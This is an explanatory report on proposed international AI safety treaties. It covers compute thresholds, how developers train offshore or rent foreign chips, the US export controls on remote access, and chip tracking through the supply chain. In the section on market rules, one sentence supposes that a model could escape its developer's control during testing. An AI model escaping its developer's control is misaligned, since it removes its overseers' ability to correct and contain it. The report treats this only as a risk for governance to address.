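# An international AI safety treaty: why it would have to cover hardware and software flows, and how it could be enforced

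## What would a treaty on AI safety standards cover?

An international AI safety treaty would commit states to one another to impose minimum safety standards on anyone who builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems on their territory. These standards might require developers to test their systems for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report accidents. Some versions would also ban the largest projects. Researchers have drafted detailed agreements of this kind, including one with numbered articles and definitions, but governments have not adopted any of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technology that such agreements would rely on, places the international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

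### The technology in brief

The drafts target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model partly by its danger, as one that developers train on broad data for use across many tasks and that is capable enough to threaten public safety.

Training produces a model. Computers process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model, of which there are hundreds of billions or more, until its outputs improve. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers usually train in two stages: pre-training on large general datasets, then post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write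 a program, and it doesn't change the weights.

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it, so few organisations can build one, but many could run one if they got the weights. Trager and colleagues conclude that rules work best before and during training, because a trained model is much harder to contain.

"Compute" means both this computing work and the capacity to do it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) distinguish two easily confused measures. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or a data centre works.

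Frontier developers link together thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for training and running large models. These chips are often compared with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the draft treaties. It rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second, or roughly 10^15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), and measures the capacity of every other chip in H100-equivalents.

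AI hardware and software cross borders in different ways. Hardware flows are the movement between countries of AI chips, their components and the machines that make them. These are physical goods that somebody has to ship. Software flows are the movement of model weights and algorithms between countries, and remote access to models from abroad. Weights can travel over the internet or on an ordinary storage device. With remote access, the weights stay on the developer's own computers, and a customer abroad sends requests to the model and gets answers back. Renting chips in a foreign data centre does not fit neatly into either category, because the chips stay where they are while somebody in another country uses them.

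### Why states might want common rules

A country can regulate its own AI companies without the agreement of other countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals made since 2023, finds that researchers give three reasons why this is not enough. AI-related harm crosses borders, competition between states can lead them to neglect safety, and checking compliance will probably take cooperation between countries because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

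A government with strict AI rules protects its citizens only from systems built by its own developers. A fraudster in any country can use an online model, and a criminal can release a chemical or biological agent far from where an AI system helped design it.

Trager and colleagues describe competition at two levels, between firms and between governments. A firm that spends months on testing falls behind a rival that does not, so each has a motive to skimp on safety. Governments face a similar temptation, since lax regulation can look like an easy way to help domestic industry. Every state might prefer that all developers be careful and still be unwilling to be the first to require it.

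Companies also have commercial reasons to want common rules. One set of requirements costs less to meet than a dozen, and firms under strict regulation want their foreign competitors to face the same rules. Trager and colleagues add that companies fear being hurt by accidents elsewhere, as the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima hurt the nuclear industry far beyond the countries where they happened.

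States could keep different laws under such a treaty. The European Union and the United States, for example, could continue to treat privacy differently if the treaty were limited to threats to public safety. The argument does require states to agree that the threats are serious, which is less certain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that takes nuclear governance as a model, notes the objection that the bombing of Hiroshima produced a unified response in 1945, whereas states have no comparable consensus about AI.

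### Rules, institution and means of checking

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides any AI safety agreement into three components. Rules state what the parties commit to. An institution enforces the rules, settles disputes and penalises violations. Technical mechanisms, such as chip tracking and on-site inspections, verify and enforce compliance.

The central rule of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above a fixed size. The draft would set up an executive council and a technical body beneath it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. To verify compliance, the treaty would rely on a register of chips, inspectors with physical access to data centres, tamper-proof cameras, and rerunning declared computations to check whether the declarations were true.

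An agreement can be strong in one component and weak in another, and many proposals rely on methods of checking compliance that current technology cannot support. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that these methods depend on tools that do not yet exist in a usable form, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how much compute a training run used. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about facilities that inspectors already know about, because inspectors can cut the power if other methods fail; finding hidden facilities is harder.

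### The main kinds of agreement

Under the loosest arrangements, states share information but do not control any flows. The AI summits, meetings of governments held so far in countries including Britain, South Korea and France, are an example. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that they help build a common understanding of the risks, give states an occasion to announce commitments, and bring national rules closer together. The British AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. Such cooperation requires little of states, which do not have to open their data centres, but it does not stop a reckless developer. Scholefield and colleagues report that many researchers find the existing initiatives insufficient because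 they rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Belfield expects summit agreements to deepen over time, perhaps into harmonised standards.

A more ambitious treaty would set shared standards for developers. Trager and colleagues propose that states agree on minimum requirements, national regulators apply them to firms, and an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. National law could then require licences for developers and data centres, outside audits, tests of models and liability for damage. The plan covers only civilian AI, because they expect military arms control to be slower and more difficult, and they note that private firms do most of the frontier work. National regulators would handle inspections so that companies would not have to reveal their secrets to foreigners.

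Safety standards are limited by what is known about making AI safe. Scher and colleagues reject shared standards for the most advanced systems for this reason. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make such systems reliably pursue what humans want. Trager and colleagues would delay their scheme until states agree on minimum standards. Whether someone finds shared standards adequate depends largely on whether they think passing today's best tests makes a model safe enough.

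Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a conditional pause on AI development. Developing a model with more than a set amount of compute would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and risk management. AI safety institutes would also examine the model periodically during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development stopped. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

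These standards depend on examining models, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge the limits of doing so. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter the result considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way in which a model might do harm. A model that scores badly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that scores well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Proposals therefore differ on whether an institute must show that a model is dangerous before it can halt the work, or the developer must show that the model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards the second, stricter rule, since the institutes in their proposal "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable.

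Caps and bans avoid that judgement by prohibiting large training runs whatever the tests find. Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They propose limiting compute because inspectors can measure it. They would rather limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They acknowledge that the drawbacks are large, since the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry would bear heavy costs and inspections might leak sensitive information.

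In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out that better algorithms and data would keep improving AI models even under a cap on compute. Scher and colleagues accept this and add restrictions on research, probably the most contentious part of their draft. Finke focuses on how a cap would end, and recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit step by step.

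A pause may also become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that stop advancing their AI while their stock of compute keeps growing. The more compute they hold, the faster a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other side has to respond. In the paper's numerical example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both carry out verified safety research during the pause. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the same problem would arise in any pause that lets the stock of chips grow.

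### Compute thresholds

Both conditional pauses and caps need a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a duty or a prohibition applies. A figure such as 10^24 FLOP means little until one turns it into chips and days. The conversion is:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second × utilisation)

Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so they achieve only a share of their top speed, called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, deliver 4 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second. They reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, while sixteen such chips need about five years.

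Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the forbidden amount of computation. They assume 50% utilisation and numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16, which doubles the chip's speed. A treaty has to settle such details. Theirs counts either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to a smaller format. It also allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network outside monitored facilities, so an unmonitored group of chips would need years to reach the limit.

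Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four name a threshold above which training is forbidden. Two of these are by Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues. The other two are *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a three-phase plan against the risk of human extinction, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025). The last column applies the formula above, with the same speed and utilisation.

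| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Time for 1,000 chips to reach the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 29 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | 9.5 months |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 79 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 79 years |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues deserves some caution because they give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, which is milder than a ban.

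The thresholds of the strictest and loosest prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would cross the lowest in about seven hours and the highest in nine and a half months. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Their treaty would forbid anyone to train these models further with more than 10^23 FLOP, but it would not try to recall them, and many of their weights are public. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, but no ban, on models above 10^25 FLOP.

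None of these numbers is based on a measurement of danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they choose a low figure for that reason. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed starting the prohibition at 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, also with Miotti as first author, sets the threshold a thousand times higher.

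A fixed compute threshold would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as algorithms improve. At that pace, a level of ability that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to reach today would take 10^24 FLOP in three years, and a fixed threshold would allow models that its drafters had meant to stop. Most drafts therefore provide for revision. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it.

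## How can AI developers escape rules that only some countries adopt?

A compute threshold binds a developer only if a country's law applies it to that developer. A country can apply its law to all training on its soil, to every company headquartered there, or to every model on sale there. A developer can escape a law that covers only local training by training its models abroad, and a law that covers only local companies by moving its headquarters abroad.

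### Moving the company

A developer can relocate by registering in a country with laxer rules and moving its key staff there. It may not have to move any chips, because many frontier developers rent theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. But if the developer kept renting the same chips, it would still be training in the old country. To escape a law on local training as well, it would have to find chips elsewhere. It would also lose any researchers who refused to move.

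Governments can write laws that still apply when a company moves abroad. American export rules depend on where a firm's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid them by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Under new rules from November 2026, chip sellers must also find out whether people or firms in China own or control the customers of a foreign data centre, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The American government added this check to catch "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Laws can also apply to individuals abroad. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese chip factories, wherever they live.

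A safety law could borrow these tests. They would work less well against a company that had moved its owners, staff and money abroad, because the old country would have little to fine or seize.

### Building data centres abroad

A developer can also keep its head office where it is and build data centres in a country with laxer rules, which moves the chips abroad. The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Data centres need land, permits and steady electricity, and the Gulf states are offering developers energy and capital.

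A data centre is subject to the law of its host country, but the developer's home country can still regulate the owner, and the country that supplies the chips can attach conditions to their sale. The United States therefore has some control even over data centres that no American owns. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Chinese companies leased access to them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and suppliers now need an American licence to ship it controlled goods, Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports. Megaspeed has denied illegally diverting chips to China.

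### Renting chips over the internet

Renting computing power abroad takes the least effort. The developer signs a contract, sends data and code to a foreign data centre, and downloads the finished weights without moving any staff.

Chinese companies have moved AI training abroad on a large scale because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The e-commerce group Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The newspaper's sources described a steady increase after April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict the H20, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The companies typically lease from data centres that non-Chinese firms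 own and operate. One operator in Singapore called the arrangement "all legally compliant".

Tan describes two more deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. The deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip, for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip.

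Not every Chinese developer went abroad. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek trained in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the American bans took effect. Chinese law also keeps private data in the country, so a company adapting a model to a Chinese client's data has to do that training in China.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so outsiders cannot properly check such estimates.

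All these companies wanted chips that American law kept out of China, and none was trying to escape safety tests. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer restrictions, but he names no company that has done so. The cases therefore show that offshore training is practical, but not how strict a safety rule would have to be to cause it. A few weeks of testing is a much smaller burden than losing access to the best chips, though a ban on large training runs, which several of the draft treaties contain, would be comparable to that loss.

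### How American law caught up with rented chips

The United States took four years to extend its chip controls to rented computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had advised that a company renting out computing capacity was not exporting. An October 2023 rule required a licence for chips going to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether this covered rentals. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took limited steps against cloud access, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

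Members of Congress tried to settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version on 12 January 2026, by 369 to 22. It would let the government control remote use of American technology that "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate's companion bill, S. 3519, covers too few kinds of cloud service. By mid-November 2026 the Senate had not passed either bill.

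BIS then acted without them. On 16 November 2026 it released an interim rule, in force from 19 November, that requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the site provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it uses for each number. The National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between linked sites, because the rule adds up their capacity. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

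The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the buyer serves no Chinese customers. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

Within days of the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times article carried by CNA. Some banks stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to serve ByteDance. An executive at another cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence. Chinese companies had expected the restrictions, however, and some were trying to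 reserve foreign capacity before the rule appeared, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

It is not clear that BIS had the power to do all this. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the unpassed bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Senator McCormick's office (2025), arguing for the Senate bill, went further, saying that BIS had no authority to require a licence for this kind of access. BIS now maintains that rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power broke the 2023 rule all along.

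The rule also does not cover chips in American data centres, because they have never left the country, so a Chinese company may still rent them there. Tan adds that a customer can evade any rule on rental by dividing a training run among several providers, renting through a shell company, or disguising its location with a virtual private network. Cloud companies would have to do most of the checking, because BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware.

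The November rule is encouraging for a safety treaty because it shows that a chip-supplying country can impose checks on data centres in other countries. But it took bipartisan fear of China to produce the rule, and much of the burden falls on the host countries. Tan warns that they may object, or switch to Chinese chips as these become available. Host governments that had joined a treaty could apply the same checks themselves, using local inspectors and courts.

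### Serving customers from abroad

A developer outside the regulated country can also sell to customers inside it over the internet, without moving anything. Only requests and answers cross the border, so serving one more country costs very little.

Indonesian developers can already use models from Alibaba or DeepSeek online at a fraction of Western prices, according to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026). An analyst at a Jakarta think tank told the magazine that Indonesian developers think Anthropic's Claude is the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one". Whatever explains the low prices, customers who choose on price would also reward a developer that saved money by skipping safety tests.

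A government can enforce its rules on foreign companies that sell to customers in its country by fining those with offices or bank accounts there. If a company has neither, the government can only block its service, and determined users can often get around the block.

### Why one careless country can matter so much

Governments are more tempted to help domestic industry with lax rules when companies can move abroad. A strict country bears the cost of its safety rules immediately, shares the benefit with the whole world and risks losing investment to its neighbours. Malaysia and Singapore benefited from American chip controls because Chinese customers turned to their data centres, and a country that stayed outside a safety treaty might hope to benefit in a similar way.

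Climate economists use the term "leakage" for emissions that rise abroad because one country restricts its own. If a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes and factories abroad emit 30 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 30%, and total emissions still fall by 70 tonnes. A leakage rate can understate the problem for AI, because if the danger comes from a single very capable model, one training run that moves abroad may undo the benefit of all the runs that the law prevented.

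In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett uses the term "weakest-link" for goods whose supply depends on the country that does least. His main example is smallpox eradication. As long as the virus circulated in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating, and the campaign succeeded only when it reached the last outbreaks, in Somalia in 1977. Climate protection is different because each country's emissions cuts add to the total whatever the others do.

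A simple calculation shows how far AI safety resembles smallpox. Suppose that there are ten frontier developers, that nine of them each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the tenth is careless and has a 10% chance. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.90) = 17.8%

If the nine careful developers became perfectly safe, the total risk would fall to 10%. Bringing the careless tenth developer up to their current standard would do slightly more good, lowering the total to 9.6%.

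The comparison has limits. In AI, the weakest link is the least careful developer with enough chips to build a dangerous model, because those without enough chips add nothing to the risk. Countries' motives also differ from those in the smallpox case. Barrett finds weakest-link problems relatively easy to solve when every country wants the result, because each has a reason to do its part once all the others have done theirs. That held for smallpox, where the main obstacle was that some poor countries could not pay, and richer ones could pay for them. But a country that hosts careless AI developers may be earning money from them, and may not believe in the danger.

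### How much compute would have to escape?

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. If a treaty covered 99% of them, 202,000 would remain outside. Suppose that someone pooled these chips for one training run, that each was about as fast as an H100, and that they achieved 40% utilisation. Together they would deliver:

202,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8.08 × 10^19 FLOP per second

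They would reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed prohibition thresholds, in about 143 days. The table applies the same formula to the cases above. It treats each Blackwell chip as a B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by the US government's measure.

| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s (American licence limit) | 39 days | 1.1 years | 106 years |
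| 2,300 Blackwell chips (INF Tech) | 5.6 days | 56 days | 15 years |
| 15,000 B200s (Tencent) | 21 hours | 8.6 days | 2.3 years |
| 202,000 H100s (1% of the world's chips) | 3.4 hours | 34 hours | 143 days |

Whether a rented cluster matters depends on where the treaty sets its threshold. Tan says that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model, and the last column supports this. But the same chips could exceed the strictest proposed threshold for prohibition, 10^24 FLOP, in less than a week. Even a customer just below the new American limit could exceed that threshold in under six weeks.

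Percentages can mislead here, because a training run needs a certain number of chips regardless of how many exist worldwide. About 79,000 H100s, or 0.4% of today's total, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year. If the world had ten times as many chips, 1% of them could complete the same run in two weeks. A treaty would then have to cover 99.9% of chips to leave out no more than 202,000.

The example does assume the worst about pooling. Training works best when very fast connections link the chips, so 202,000 chips scattered among a thousand owners would be far less dangerous than the same number in one place. The same capacity in B200s would also cost about $7 billion at the price Tencent agreed to pay. A start-up could not afford that, but it is only about 1% of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. An amount this size would also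 be hard to notice. Researchers have traced only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling into China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

### What keeps developers where they are

Sceptics can reply that developers are much less mobile than this suggests. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and projects move faster there than in most other countries. A company that left would need new sources of power and capital. It might also lose partners who work beside its staff. Huawei, for instance, has stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou to help DeepSeek adapt its models to Chinese chips.

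These ties make it harder to move a company than a training run. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their models in Southeast Asia while keeping their headquarters and main customers in China. Companies could therefore avoid a safety law that covered only domestic training by training abroad. If the law covered a country's own companies wherever they trained, they could escape it only by relocating, which is the hardest route.

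The Chinese cases also involve a foreign government's restrictions, and Beijing had no reason to help Washington keep Nvidia chips from Alibaba. A developer's own government would usually enforce a safety law, and it has far more power over the company, which is a good reason to expect less evasion of ordinary safety standards than of chip controls. This reasoning applies less to companies that start up in lax countries, or to governments that want a dangerous project to succeed. American dominance may not last either. The Carnegie Endowment calls the lead fragile because power shortages, permits and political opposition are slowing construction. Even now, a quarter of clusters are outside the United States, which is far more than 1%.

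Regulators can also set rules for foreign developers that serve customers in their market. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. Most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that trains in Malaysia or moves to Dubai still has these duties unless it gives up its European customers.

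Rules that only some countries adopt can influence what companies do elsewhere. A firm that has to test its model for Europe may find it simplest to sell the same tested model everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". The effect is weaker when a company can easily offer Europeans a different model or delay the European launch, and both are fairly easy with online services.

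Market rules also work best against dangers that begin with a sale, such as a fraudster using a chatbot. But thieves could steal a model's weights before its release, a model could escape its developer's control during testing, or the developer could keep its most capable model for its own use. The AI Act does cover some of the development stage. A company that intends to sell in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be before training ends, and it must consider risks that arise from development. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as systems used only for military or national security purposes. A company with no plans to sell a model in Europe has no obligations to the Commission for training it, however dangerous the model might be.

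## Why would a treaty have to track AI chips?

European law applies to developers that want European customers, and companies that want American chips for their data centres have to follow American law. A treaty would also have to cover a developer that sells nothing abroad and keeps its project secret. Even that developer needs thousands of AI chips, so most of the draft agreements try to control where the chips go.

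Computing power is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons. Outsiders can detect large training runs, because they need physical sites that use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers. Regulators can count operations to estimate roughly how capable a model is likely to be. Chips are also easier to control because they are expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Chips are hard to duplicate too, since very few companies know how to run the factories that make them, whereas anyone can copy a file of model weights for almost nothing.

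### From factory to data centre

The main parts of an AI chip are a logic die, which is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which sit beside the die and feed it data. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic dies. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the die to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative of comparable scale.

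Monitors would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Packaging seems to be the best step at which to register a chip, because it produces a complete processor that has not yet gone to a customer. Counting dies as they leave the factory would give too high a number, because some turn out to be faulty, and a die without memory is of little use.

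Records from the other steps would help inspectors notice missing chips. If a chip needs six stacks of memory and the memory makers delivered six million stacks for it, the packager should be able to account for about a million chips. Researchers outside the industry already make rougher estimates of this kind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a dataset on how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use.

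American law already gives these factories a checking role. Under a rule of January 2025, foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) and packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip is subject to export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lets them overcome this presumption in a few ways, for example if it has approved the chip's designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that under the stricter November 2026 rule, foundries and packagers need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer has approved or authorised status. A treaty could add a register to these checks, but this would be politically awkward because the most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

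Koopmanschap and Barten also propose that states refuse to send chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty, and halt any factory that inspectors can't track. As a last resort, the parties could stop all production of new AI chips. A factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. Secret production would become more feasible if developers could build dangerous models with fewer or simpler chips. Consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which the paper leaves out, might then matter too.

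### New chips and the existing stock

Tracking production would not account for chips that companies already own. Scher and colleagues want states to locate those chips too, because each party would need assurance that no other was using them for a secret project. Dozens of existing models exceed the draft's limit on training, so enough chips to break that limit are already in use. Intelligence agencies and domestic police would look for undeclared chips, using sales records, mandatory reports and tips from whistleblowers.

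If production tracking worked, this search would be a large but mostly one-time job at the start of the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, and had attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips, though it had looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

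Some of this tracing was estimation, and nobody checked serial numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the group divides Nvidia's sales among buyers using company statements, capital spending and analysts' estimates. The total also appears to measure capacity in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates one million H100-equivalents with about 5% of it. Capacity can differ greatly from the number of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs, with the capacity of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

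The changelog also records that Epoch AI overstated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents until April 2026 because it counted some of Oracle's chips twice. A million H100s running at 40% utilisation could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed prohibition thresholds, in 29 days. An accidental counting error can therefore be as large as the hidden stock of chips that a treaty would most need to find.

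The longer states wait to register new AI chips, the more unregistered chips they will have to find later. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, the total stock will grow at about the same rate, and starting the register a year late will leave about 2.5 times as much unregistered capacity to find. States could start the register before they agree on any limits.

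### American chip controls since 2022

The United States has made the most ambitious attempt so far to control who gets AI chips. It did this to stay ahead of China rather than to make AI safer, but it had to solve many of the problems that a treaty would face.

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised it a year later. The 2022 rule had considered both a chip's own speed and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the revision dropped the data-exchange test, so designers could no longer escape the controls by slowing the connections. The revision also added a limit on performance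 density to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead. Exports to more than forty countries and territories now needed licences, and officials would refuse applications for China by default. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not on the list.

Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, before the US government restricted it in April 2025. The US government relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

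In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more capable chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It allowed case-by-case licences for chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000, about 1.3 times that of an H100, and limited their memory speed. The faster Blackwell chips remained off limits.

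The strict conditions capped shipments of any chip model to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, and barred shipments that would make American customers wait longer. Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. Before export, an independent American laboratory had to test at least a sample of the chips in each shipment. The buyer also bore a 25% tariff on chips passing through the United States.

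IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. These chips would have been useful. IFP notes that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips from the same generation as the H200.

China was less eager to buy Nvidia's H200 chips than the US had expected. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that ten companies had permission by May 2026 but held back after guidance from their government. Chinese officials reportedly feared that the chips had hidden vulnerabilities, since they had to pass through American territory.

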